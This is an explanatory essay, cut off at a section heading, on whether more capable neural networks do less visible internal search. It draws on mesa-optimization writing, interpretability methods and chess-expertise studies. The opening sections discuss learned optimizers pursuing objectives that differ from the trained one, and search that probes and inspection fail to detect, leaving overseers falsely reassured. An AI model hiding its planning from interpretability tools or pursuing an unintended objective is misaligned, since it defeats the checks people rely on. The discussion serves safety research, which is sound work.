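# Whether greater competence means less visible search in learned systems

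## Search, lookahead and what it means to detect them

A chess program that searches lists the legal moves, works out what could follow from each, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. A neural network trained on enough games can produce a strong move in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). Its design doesn't require it to compare possible continuations during that pass, and whether it does depends on the calculation that training produced. Nobody wrote that calculation down, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the network's behaviour or its internal numbers.

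Psychologists have often described strong chess players as people who look at few moves and recognise the right one, but this account is not fully settled. As van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) note, research on chess has credited experts with better pattern recognition, deeper search, or both. If strong players do search less and networks develop the same way, the most capable networks might show the least search, and someone who inspected them for it could be falsely reassured.

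### The mesa-optimizer and the doubts about it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave concern about search inside trained networks its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through settings of a network's weights for ones that reduce the error. The trained network might be an optimizer too, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

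The danger is that the network's objective may not match the one that training rewarded. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior in those mazes will not reveal which.

Internal structure decides whether a system counts as an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the reason for defining optimizers by their structure. A network that searches and a network that relies on many heuristics (rules that score an option or pick an action without working out its consequences) can behave identically throughout training, then differently in a situation that is new to both. In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) assumes that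 search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but notes that search might prove neither necessary nor sufficient.

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well, with no search built into the program around it, would have to learn something like a tree search internally. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that even if some network did search, a larger one given the same training might not, because it would have room for enough heuristics to play well without searching.

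Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that people mostly don't fit the definition, because a brain usually weighs three or four alternatives at most, and heuristics have eliminated most of the options before that comparison starts. One reply described a prisoner who reads, exercises and chats for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on his escape. He spends his time much like an inmate with no plans, but for the person designing the prison he is nearly as dangerous as someone who plots all day. So even if Barnett is right about how little people search, the little they do may still be important.

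Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) give the fullest statement of the doubt in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. They picture a grandmaster with one second to move, which is too little time for a tree search, so the move comes from heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. They add that as players improve, their rules for discarding moves improve too and they skip more steps, sometimes because they already know the best play for the next several moves. They expect networks to be similar, with bits of search mixed in among many heuristics. They based this conjecture on how networks are built and on the analogy with chess players. As a test, they predicted that a network trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) would not rediscover the textbook algorithm.

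### Selection and control

Much of the disagreement depends on what "search" means. In the narrow sense, which is the easiest to test, search means generating several candidates, evaluating them and choosing among them based on the evaluations. A policy maps situations directly to actions.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, drew a closely related distinction in response to the mesa-optimizer paper. Selection means trying out options and comparing them. His prototype is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate solution and gets a score for it, then outputs one choice. Control means steering along a single path, without the chance to try others. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only once, so it can't compare flights. A thermostat is simpler still, since it reads the temperature and corrects it without considering any alternative. Tree search and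 the thermostat are clear examples of selection and control, but many systems contain both. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, because it can't take a move back, but it uses selection to choose each move. Demski also found control inside selection, because a good search algorithm has to decide which option to examine next, and each decision uses computation that it can't recover.

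The better a system is at picking which candidates to examine, the fewer it needs, which complicates the question of whether competence makes search less visible. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, treats search as a matter of degree, with more candidates making a process more search-like. In the discussion below the post, he adds that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a worse option and would simply be control. His definition therefore almost guarantees some decline in search as skill increases. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, objected that search means any general method that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a good plan. People solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few complete solutions. Vendrov and Wentworth agree on this description, but Wentworth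 counts the process as advanced search, while Vendrov calls it "not very search-like".

Lookahead is search over future states, which means working out what would follow from an action before taking it. A network that scores every legal move by a learned rule and outputs the highest-scoring one compares candidates in a limited sense, but it doesn't consider future states. The more informative experiments on game-playing networks therefore test for lookahead. Having a plan also differs from searching for one, since a system could retrieve a good plan ready-made. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines a plan as a sequence of actions from a start to a goal, and search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best.

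The distinction matters for safety because people tend to worry less about controllers. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski reports the usual argument that it is hard to see why a network would have memorised effective strategies for a goal that training never rewarded, whereas a network that searches could work them out on the spot.

### A small tree

Cognitive scientists mostly model human planning as search through a tree of possible futures, as Kuperwajs (2026) observes in a review. Even for a very small tree, there is no single answer to how much search took place.

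Suppose two players are looking at the same position. The wide player considers six first moves and three replies to each. That makes 6 positions after one ply (a move by one player) and 6 × 3 = 18 after two, so the wide player searches 24 nodes (positions considered) to a depth of 2. The narrow player considers two first moves and follows each along a single line for six plies, which makes 2 × 6 = 12 nodes to a depth of 6. The narrow player searches less by breadth (two first moves against six) and by nodes (12 against 24), but three times as deep.

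To reach depth 6 with six first moves and three continuations at every later ply, a player would need 6 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) = 2,184 nodes. The narrow player needs only 12 because a heuristic has already ruled out the other 2,172. If the narrow player also knows how each line runs, it can skip steps in the way Hobbhahn and Peigné describe, jumping from the first move straight to the position after the sixth ply and covering the same distance with 4 nodes. An observer who counted only nodes would record a fall from 24 to 12 to 4 and might conclude that planning was disappearing.

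### Three different claims

The claim that more competent systems search less visibly could therefore mean that they search less, that their search is structured differently, or that they search as much as before in a form our tools don't detect.

If more competent systems search less, they no longer do some of the computation they once did. The mechanism is usually called amortization. The system stores the results of earlier search or learning, so later decisions need less computation. Whether training favours amortization is a separate debate.

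A change of shape is compatible with any amount of search. The narrow player is one example. Another comes from Kees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, who point out that people often search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player may look for threats, since every successful plan has to deal with them, and a threat is not a candidate move. In *Reasoning is not search*, a chess player goes through his own thinking in one game and finds very little tree search in it; he was working out what his next moves had to achieve and then finding moves that did so. An experimenter who counted candidate moves would have credited him with almost nothing. (It is one game, and his own account of it.)

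Kees and janus also explain how search could continue undetected. Strong players remember a board as a few familiar groups of pieces, which shrinks the space they have to search. A network may compress its candidates in a similar way. This would make its search more efficient but also harder to detect, because the more it compresses the candidates, the fewer regularities remain to distinguish them from noise.

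Any of the three can hold on one set of problems and fail on another. In tic-tac-toe, a child works out what the opponent might do, while an adult remembers, so a study that followed one person from childhood would record search falling to zero. The same adult would start calculating again in an unfamiliar chess endgame. On a fixed problem, practice should reduce search in any system that can remember. At the limit of a system's ability, where it runs out of stored answers, search may stay constant or grow as the system improves, because the limit moves too. Researchers can't distinguish these patterns by giving novices and experts the same easy positions. Problems at the limit matter more for safety, because an unintended objective would show up in new situations.

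### Ways of looking

Some methods look for search without examining the system's internals. Psychologists ask people to think aloud or to list the moves they considered. Raab et al. asked chess players for their intuitive choice, further candidate moves and the best move, repeating a 2022 study. In that earlier study, experts generated only a few options and often picked the first. Researchers can also vary thinking time and check whether choices improve with more of it. This works on people and on networks that can run for extra steps, but not on a single forward pass through a fixed stack of layers, because the number of steps is fixed. With language models, researchers can count the alternatives in the reasoning trace, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer.

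The remaining methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from them, such as the move the network will play two turns later. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso described the hope behind much of this work, which is that a network holds candidate plans and evaluations of them, and that probes could detect both. But probes find correlations, and Kees and janus give the example of a probe that seems to read "king safety" from the chess network AlphaZero but may be reading the number of pieces on the board.

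Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a network's output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, on puzzles such as one where White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it, and a white rook then mates on h4. To see whether the choice of the knight move depends on that later rook move, a researcher can take activations tied to the h4 square from a run on an altered position, where the mate fails, and paste them into the run on the original. If the network's preference for the knight move collapses, the choice depends on those activations. Ablation is a cruder test, in which a researcher removes a component, often by setting its activations to zero, and records what the network can no longer do. The logit lens feeds the activations of a middle layer into the network's output stage, which shows what the network would output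 if it stopped there. Kees and janus read the results on language models as a sign that a candidate answer appears in early layers and later layers refine it.

| Method | What a positive result can show | What a negative result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken reports | The person considered at least the options named | Nothing more reached words, though more may have happened |
| Extra thinking time | Further computation helps, through search or through checking | Time made no difference at this difficulty |
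| Reasoning traces | The model wrote out alternatives, which may or may not have driven its answer | Any search took place in the activations or not at all |
| Probes | The information is present, whether or not the network uses it | This kind of probe cannot read it |
| Activation patching | The output depends on what those activations carry | These activations don't matter for these inputs |
| Ablation | The behaviour needs this component | The behaviour survives without it, perhaps because another part takes over |
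| Logit lens | The provisional answer changes from layer to layer | The output stage finds no change, though other work may be going on |

Kees and janus identify the weakness shared by the entries in the right-hand column. A researcher who wants to know whether a network proposes candidates ends up testing only whether it does so in a format that a linear probe would find. A null result is then equally consistent with a network that doesn't search and one whose search the probe can't read.

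One way around this is to choose a task without shortcuts. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* proposed a game that starts from a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the result with a new string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. Random play wins half the time. The function leaves no usable pattern to learn, so a player who nearly always wins must have worked out where different letters lead, even if probes don't detect the search. Chess has many patterns to learn, so strong play alone doesn't show whether a network searches.

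## What experts report when they think aloud

Strong play doesn't show whether a person searches either, but psychologists can ask. Much of the research on expert thinking goes back to Adriaan de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English version of a doctoral thesis that appeared in Dutch in 1946. Between 1938 and 1943, de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player, had other players choose moves while thinking aloud. He began when a tournament brought several foreign grandmasters to the Netherlands, and he continued on the ships taking players to and from a team event in Buenos Aires. Two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, took part.

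### Grandmasters and strong amateurs

Each player saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and had to find a move as though the game were his own. There was no tape recorder, so the experimenter wrote down what the player said, and the player had to name pieces and squares clearly enough for someone else to follow. A session could last ten minutes or thirty. From these notes, de Groot counted the different first moves the player considered and all the moves the player mentioned, and measured the length of the player's longest line.

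Nineteen players worked on a position that de Groot called A. White can win by taking a knight on d5 with a bishop. If Black recaptures with the other knight, he loses a piece. If he recaptures with a bishop, he loses a rook for a lesser piece, and if he recaptures with a pawn, his remaining knight can't safely move. None of this takes long to work out. The hard part is considering the move at all, because it gives up a strong attacking bishop for a knight. Many of the weaker players never mentioned it.

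The stronger players in de Groot's study did not calculate deeper, though he had expected them to. He compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were among the best club players in Amsterdam. The grandmasters considered 4.2 first moves on average and the experts 3.4. Their longest lines averaged 6.8 and 6.6 plies, and they mentioned 35 and 31 moves altogether. The grandmasters took 9.6 minutes and the experts 12.8, though one slow expert accounts for much of that gap. Yet de Groot judged that four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed their chance to win.

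De Groot concluded that the grandmasters understood the position much sooner, and in 1944 he tested this with four players: Euwe, himself (as a weak master), an expert and an ordinary club player. They looked at each position for a few seconds and then reconstructed it from memory. Over 14 positions Euwe averaged 93% and de Groot 91%, against 70% for the expert and 53% for the club player. After seeing one position for five seconds, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly and suggested taking a knight with a rook, the only winning move.

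De Groot compared very good chess players with the best, but writers on expertise have often misquoted him as finding that experts and novices search alike. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet documented the error in *Thinking & Reasoning* in 2008. Three of de Groot's five experts had won the championship of the Amsterdam chess federation. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) puts his comparison group about 600 points above the average player on the Elo scale of playing strength. A 200-point lead on that scale means an expected score of about 76%.

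So his result covers only the improvement from expert to grandmaster, and even in that range it doesn't show that better players search less. The grandmasters considered slightly more first moves than the experts, although with five players in each group the difference means little.

### Chunks and templates

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon used the memory task and found that a master who rebuilt a position after seeing it for five seconds put the pieces down in larger groups than weaker players did. Their explanation became known as chunking theory. It holds that over years of practice a player memorizes many chunks, which are small groups of pieces that tend to occur together. Some chunks are linked to useful information, such as which moves are often good when that group is on the board. The player recognizes chunks in the position, recalls the moves linked to them, and looks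 ahead only from those moves. Chassy and Gobet report that estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000, and all of these estimates are indirect.

In this theory, recognition prunes the search tree. Gobet explains in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998) that Chase and Simon expected it to keep search below a hundred nodes, with little difference between skill levels. The theory's weak point was its assumption that even an expert needs about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory, which experiments contradicted.

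Gobet and Simon repaired the theory by adding templates. A chunk that a player uses often enough becomes a template, which has a fixed core of pieces, plus slots that the player can quickly fill with whatever varies. Templates also link to plans, evaluations and other templates. A player who knows a typical position from move 20 of an opening may go straight from it to the kind of endgame it tends to produce, without working through the moves in between. Hobbhahn and Peigné had this kind of skipping in mind when they wrote about grandmasters.

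Stored sequences can keep experts from playing better moves. Pertti Saariluoma gave masters positions in which one side could force checkmate by two routes, and they usually chose the familiar one even though it took more moves.

According to template theory, the same learning can increase or decrease how much a player searches. A player who has attached moves to patterns can search deeper in the same time, because running a line forward takes him little effort. Once he has also attached evaluations to those patterns, he can stop early, because he has no reason to look beyond a position he already knows is winning. Gobet suggests that players learn the moves before the evaluations, which are vaguer and harder to acquire. Search would then grow as a player improves and shrink again near the top. Gobet proposed this order to explain results he already had, so those results can't also be used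 to test it.

### Forty-eight players on the same position

In 1986 Gobet gave position A to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. They had up to 30 minutes and spoke into a tape recorder.

One transcript shows how a player's speech is converted into measures of search. A 24-year-old Expert with an Elo rating of 2001 spent two minutes assessing the position, saying, for example, that White should build an attack on the king's side. Such remarks don't count as nodes. He then went through twelve short lines in eleven minutes, starting from eight different first moves. Gobet counted 52 nodes and a maximum depth of 9 plies. The player finally chose a pawn move, which Gobet scored 1 out of 5. He never considered starting with the winning bishop capture.

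These are the averages for the four groups:

| | Masters (2200–2450 Elo) | Experts (2000–2200) | Class A (1800–2000) | Class B (1600–1800) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of move (0 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Masters from Class A and from Class B |
| First moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Masters from Class A |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | Masters from Class B |
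| Greatest depth (plies) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 | None |
| Nodes | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 | None |
| Minutes of taking stock | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | Class B from Masters and from Class A |

Masters and Class A players examined almost the same number of nodes, but the Masters considered half as many first moves. Dividing average nodes by average first moves gives roughly 18 nodes per first move for the Masters and 9 for Class A players. The Masters searched half as much when measured by breadth, almost the same amount by nodes, and more by mean depth. They also tended to go over the same move several times in a row, while Class A players jumped back and forth between moves.

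However, breadth doesn't fall steadily with skill. Class B players considered fewer first moves than Class A players, and the Experts didn't differ significantly from any other group on any measure. Great depth isn't a reliable sign of skill either. The longest line, at 23 plies, came from a Class A player. Gobet thinks the player didn't know when to stop because he couldn't judge the positions until he reached a very simple endgame.

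The lack of a significant difference in nodes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Masters mentioned a mean of 58.0 nodes and Class B players 33.9, but with twelve players in a group and so much variation, the test could have missed a real difference. The Masters' standard deviation was 51, and one Master mentioned 177 nodes while one Class A player mentioned 4. The positive results also need some caution, because Gobet tested more than a dozen measures on a single position and a couple only just reached significance.

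Gobet also asked how much of the Masters' advantage the reported search could explain. Elo rating accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for search depth and number of nodes. So among players who reported similar amounts of search, higher-rated players still tended to choose better moves. Gobet suspects that pattern recognition explains much of this difference, but his experiment didn't measure it directly.

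### Harder positions

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who believed his colleagues overemphasised recognition, argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in search. He also argued that if strong players search deeper, recognition can't be the main source of their skill. The second argument fails because a player who recognises good moves quickly can follow a line further, so a recognition theorist might expect greater depth. Gobet was surprised that the differences were so small.

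Neil Charness had found in 1981 that mean search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points, and the figure for the Swiss players was similar, at 0.6. But Charness's best players were only at Expert level, and he suggested that depth might stop rising above that level. Saariluoma's results from 1990 suggest that search may even decline. On tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, the amount his players searched rose and then fell as their ratings increased. Masters at around 2200 Elo searched the most, with 52 nodes and a mean depth of 5.1 moves. The international master and the grandmaster averaged 23 nodes and 3.6 moves. De Groot's records show a similar drop on position A, from 93 nodes for two masters to 35 for the five grandmasters.

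This is the best evidence from spoken reports that the strongest players search less, but it comes from very few people. Saariluoma seems to have tested only one player with each of the two highest titles. His positions may also have been easy for them. Position A probably was, since a player who evaluates well can establish that White is winning by looking at most nine plies ahead.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that search increased strongly with skill. Better players searched deeper, faster and through more nodes, and the strongest players' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies.

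Campitelli's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, gives the details of what seems to be the same experiment. The four players were a grandmaster, an international master, an Expert and a Class B player. On average they searched 370, 405, 153 and 88 nodes per position, respectively, in lines with mean depths of 13.8, 10.5, 7.4 and 2.8 plies. (The averages cover three positions, but only two for the Class B player because of a technical problem.) On one position the international master considered only one first move but still searched 456 nodes, in lines of up to 28 plies.

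Some of the contrast comes from repetition. Strong players often went back over the same moves, and without the repeats the grandmaster's count falls from 370 nodes to 182 and the Class B player's from 88 to 59. Campitelli also told the players that two of the positions had a unique solution, which nobody knows in a real game and which must have encouraged them to keep looking. But the grandmaster still mentioned more nodes than the Class B player, 310 to 90, in the remaining position, which was one of de Groot's and came with his instructions.

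Four people are too few to establish how search changes with rating, but one grandmaster who works through hundreds of nodes shows that the 35 nodes in de Groot's study weren't a limit. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that strong players rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have the time. This fits the possibility that practice removes search from familiar problems while search at the limit of a player's ability stays the same or grows.

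*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* tested chess players who specialized in particular openings on problems from those openings and from others. On familiar openings, they did about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. They also searched more deeply and less broadly on these problems than on unfamiliar ones. Because the same players worked on both kinds of problem, this difference came from familiarity rather than general skill.

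The most recent of these studies, *Expertise in Complex Decision Making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011), comes closer to de Groot. It repeated his procedure with two positions and 22 players, from Class A up to grandmaster. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the rest, and all the players searched much faster than those in earlier studies. Even so, Connors and colleagues judged that their findings supported de Groot's overall conclusion and the recognition models. Campitelli also worked on the 2004 study, and the two are compatible if skill leads to much more search only on positions that demand it.

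### One option at a time

Outside chess, people who doubt that experts weigh alternatives often point to firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise. They examined 156 decision points and found that in over 80% of them, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of some kind and taken the action that went with it. They found evidence that he had compared two or more options in less than 12%. They summed up this pattern as the recognition-primed decision model.

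The recognition-primed model leaves room for lookahead, although the commander as described above has a policy and doesn't search. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), experts recognise a pattern, simulate how things would turn out, and then act. Suppose a commander considers sending a crew in through the back of a building, pictures the floor giving way under them, and keeps them outside. He has looked ahead by working out the consequences of one option, but by the narrow definition he hasn't searched, because he compared no candidates. An experimenter who counted options would miss this lookahead, and would also miss nearly everything that Campitelli's international master did with his single first move.

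The percentages also depend on memory. De Groot had rejected questioning players afterwards because he thought nobody could reliably reconstruct a train of thought longer than a few minutes. Commanders at a fire may decide faster than that, but they were recalling the incident later and could easily have forgotten options they rejected. The figures cover only commanders, so they don't show whether beginners compare more options.

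Some experts don't think of what they do as making decisions. ShadowBox Training reports that the first fire chief Klein interviewed began by saying that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. Klein didn't accept this claim, which would have left him with nothing to study.

### Openings as compiled search

Strong chess players often do no search in the opening because they have memorised the moves. Chassy and Gobet describe this knowledge as "compiled search". Many people worked out the good moves over decades of play and analysis, and a player can now learn them without repeating that work. This is amortization, except that other people did most of the search.

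To estimate how much players memorise, Chassy and Gobet analysed 76,562 games from 2008 between players rated 1600 to 2399. They used a chess program's database of known openings to find the first move in each game that departed from it, and assumed that the player who made that move had known the theory up to that point. If White's third move was the first unknown one, for example, they credited White with knowing four plies. Stronger players stayed within known theory for longer. Chassy and Gobet combined these depths with an estimate of how many alternatives branch off along the way, and calculated that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

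The estimate is rough because a player may leave the known line to play a surprise prepared at home, or may follow it for a move or two without having learned it. But even a much lower figure would mean that masters play many good moves without needing to work them out.

A master asked to think aloud in the middle of such a line might accurately report almost nothing. Here greater competence does mean less search, but each memorised move saves search in only one position. Opponents therefore prepare new moves to take a player out of the positions he has memorised. He then has to rely on more general patterns and on looking ahead.

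### What a spoken report leaves out

Apart from the database of openings, all this evidence depends on what people said. De Groot considered a transcript fairly reliable about what it contained but unreliable about what it omitted. Some steps never reach the player's awareness. Others pass faster than he can speak, so he must leave them out or slow down his thinking. He may have thoughts that he can't readily put into words, and he may suppress a line when he notices a mistake in it. Reluctance to be wrong badly affected at least one grandmaster, Savielly Tartakower, who was also a well-known chess journalist. He began one session with elegant but noncommittal remarks about the position.

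Speaking also changes the thinking. Most of the players said that it slowed them down markedly, and de Groot believed that it made them think more explicitly than usual. The effect varied considerably between players. Euwe wasn't much disturbed, but Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found it hard to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. Comparing the two men by the number of nodes they mentioned would therefore partly measure how easily they talked.

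Players may omit more from their reports as they become more skilled, which would distort comparisons between strong and weak players. According to the theory, players can't inspect their chunks and templates, so the more they rely on these, the less they can report. Barr (2024), in *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, tested a related idea on 30 players, some rated above 1900 Elo and some below 1400. After they had made a move, he asked them to describe how they chose it, and he scored how many of four phases of thought they recalled, from first taking in the position to confirming the choice. He concluded that skilled players remember less of the process. The sample was small and divided over several conditions, and recalling a decision afterwards isn't the same as thinking aloud. If the effect does carry over to thinking aloud, node counts underestimate search most in the strongest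 players. The rising trends that Charness and Campitelli found would then be steeper than they look, and the fall at the top of Saariluoma's curve might be partly a fall in what players could report.

The speed of speech probably did not keep the older counts low. Gobet's Swiss Masters mentioned 4.8 nodes a minute, and he thought people might be unable to process more than about eight. Campitelli's grandmaster mentioned 12 a minute on average, and 16 on one position. The Swiss Masters could presumably have reported more lines if they had been consciously following them.

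Fast evaluation is harder to rule out. A player who dismisses a move in a fraction of a second because the resulting position looks bad has generated a candidate, looked one ply ahead and scored the result, perhaps without being aware of it. Gobet notes that, when asked afterwards, players report very little search during their first five seconds with a position. He thinks this supports the view that recognition directs a master's eyes to the important squares. But if evaluations are too quick to notice, reports would miss the most during those seconds. Euwe's account is compatible with his having recognised the winning rook capture, but also with his having tried and discarded several other moves too quickly to remember them. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to study the moves people choose, for instance by having them play against the clock or by fitting models to their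 moves in a four-in-a-row game.

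## What timed play and fitted models show about expert planning

Looking ahead takes time, while recognising a familiar pattern takes very little. Psychologists can therefore try to separate the two by hurrying players, without relying on players' accounts of their own thinking. If strong players owe their advantage to search, a fast clock should take much of it away. They should keep most of it if it comes from recognition. In the theory of intuition that Chassy and colleagues (2023) describe, information enters a template in about 250 milliseconds, so even a player with five seconds for a move has time to use several.

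### Strong players in a hurry

Calderwood and Klein, who also interviewed the fire commanders, ran an early test with Crandall in 1988 that compared speed chess with chess at a normal pace. Two grandmasters rated the quality of the moves, which seemed only slightly worse in speed chess. But according to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Chabris and Hearst later objected that these ratings hadn't distinguished Masters from Class B players even at the normal pace. Those groups differ by several hundred Elo points, so the ratings could easily have missed a decline caused by hurrying.

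Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined simultaneous matches that world champion Garry Kasparov played against national teams of four to eight players. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, yet he played only slightly below his usual strength. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to chess at this level than looking ahead does.

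Kasparov's loss was about 100 Elo points. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubt that he would have called that slight, since it would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. His results also varied widely. After adding four more matches, Gobet reported a median performance of 2682 Elo with an interquartile range of about 204 points, so the middle half of the results spanned about twice the loss.

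Chabris and Hearst (2003) used more games, and a computer instead of human judges. They took games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters played rapid games at under 30 seconds a move and blindfold games at about the same speed. They compared these with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid play substantial, and took it as evidence that search mattered more than Chase and Simon had believed.

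Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that the increase should have been larger if strong play depended mainly on search. He also objected to the statistics, which treated moves in the same game as independent and did not show whether a few players had made most of the blunders.

Gobet's main argument depends on how much a sixfold cut in time should weaken a player who relies on search, and nobody had worked that out. Simple arithmetic suggests that the effect might be very small. In a tree with three continuations at every ply, each extra ply triples the number of positions, so a player who can examine only a sixth as many positions loses less than two plies of depth. Gobet also remarked that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders.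 That weakens his case, because a count of blunders would miss much of the decline in the grandmasters' play.

Another difficulty is that recognition also takes time. In Chase and Simon's theory, a player recognises patterns in every position he imagines as well as the one on the board, so a hurried player recognises less and searches less. Both camps therefore expected time pressure to weaken play, but neither had predicted by how much.

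Kasparov's matches and the Monaco games also involved only the very best players, so they can't show whether time pressure hurts strong players more than weak ones. Van Harreveld and his co-authors tested this by comparing games under different time controls, first among players of varied strength on an online chess server and then in world championship matches. In both sets of games, the skill gap between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. If a player rated 200 points above his opponent scores the expected 76% in slow games but only 70% in fast ones, for example, hurrying has hurt him more than his opponent. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

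This is the best support from timed play for the idea that experts depend on search, but chance could also explain it. Fast games probably contain more accidents, which would bring the results closer to even whatever the stronger player's skill consists of.

Some newer evidence points the other way. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, a chess program's initial choice was already the best move. In the other, a deeper search found a better move, which raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. In that second position, weaker players chose far better moves as the time control grew longer. Stronger players also improved, but they already chose quite good moves in the fastest games.

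Hurrying therefore hurt the weaker players most. But the stronger players may have had less room to improve, and many of them may have already seen a position that recurs thousands of times after the thirtieth ply. If so, the result fits the earlier finding that practice removes search from familiar problems.

### The first move and the final one

Moxley and colleagues (2012) measured the value of thinking without rushing the players. They gave chess players up to five minutes on a problem and compared the first move each player considered with the move finally chosen. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves than the ones they first considered.

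Experts gained from the remaining minutes, so they were not simply recognising the right move. A player who changes to a better move has considered at least two candidates, which involves search even in the narrow sense. The comparison may understate the gain if strong players reject some poor moves too quickly to notice.

Weaker players may have particular trouble with problems that require calculation. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) asked players at three skill levels for a fast choice, further candidate moves and a best choice. Players at the lower levels did worse on tactical positions, where the consequences are immediate, than on strategic ones, and time pressure increased this difference. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple prediction that time pressure mostly hurts strong players. A possible explanation is that strong players can calculate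 more in a short time, as Campitelli's grandmaster did when he thought aloud.

### Where strong players spend their time

We can learn little about search from average thinking time if players think for a long time about some positions and hardly at all about others. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined how players divided their time in 12.5 million Lichess games (519 million moves). It excluded the first moves of each game, where players often follow memorised openings.

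To estimate how much a position rewarded thought, they used the chess program Stockfish. A search to depth 1 stood for a player's first impression and a search to depth 15, which plays above grandmaster level, stood for the truth. The benefit of computation is the difference in value between the two preferred moves:

benefit = U(best move after deep search) − U(best move after shallow search)

Here U is the chance of winning as the deep search estimates it. In one example, the shallow search gives taking a pawn with the queen as the best move. The deep search finds that this would let White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so its best move is to offer an exchange of queens. Thinking is very valuable in that position. When both searches give the same move, the benefit is zero.

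Players spent longer on positions where the benefit was greater. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, they took about 6.7 seconds more in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds more in one-minute games. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players under every time control, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. To check that the difference hadn't arisen because Stockfish's depth-1 search resembles strong players' first impressions, they replaced that search with a model trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the result held.

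Players can't know how much thinking will help before they have done it, so the researchers built a second measure from the uncertainty of the shallow evaluations. This measure predicted thinking time better than the first measure did. Even when the first impression was correct and thinking could gain nothing, players took longer if several moves had a fair chance of being best.

Time is an indirect measure of search, since a player may spend it checking a single line or hesitating. Still, the finding affects how to compare experts with novices. If stronger players concentrate their thinking on positions where it helps most, they may seem to search less in a sample of easy positions and more in a sample of difficult ones. De Groot's position A and Campitelli's harder positions could have produced opposite results for this reason.

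### A model that plays four-in-a-row

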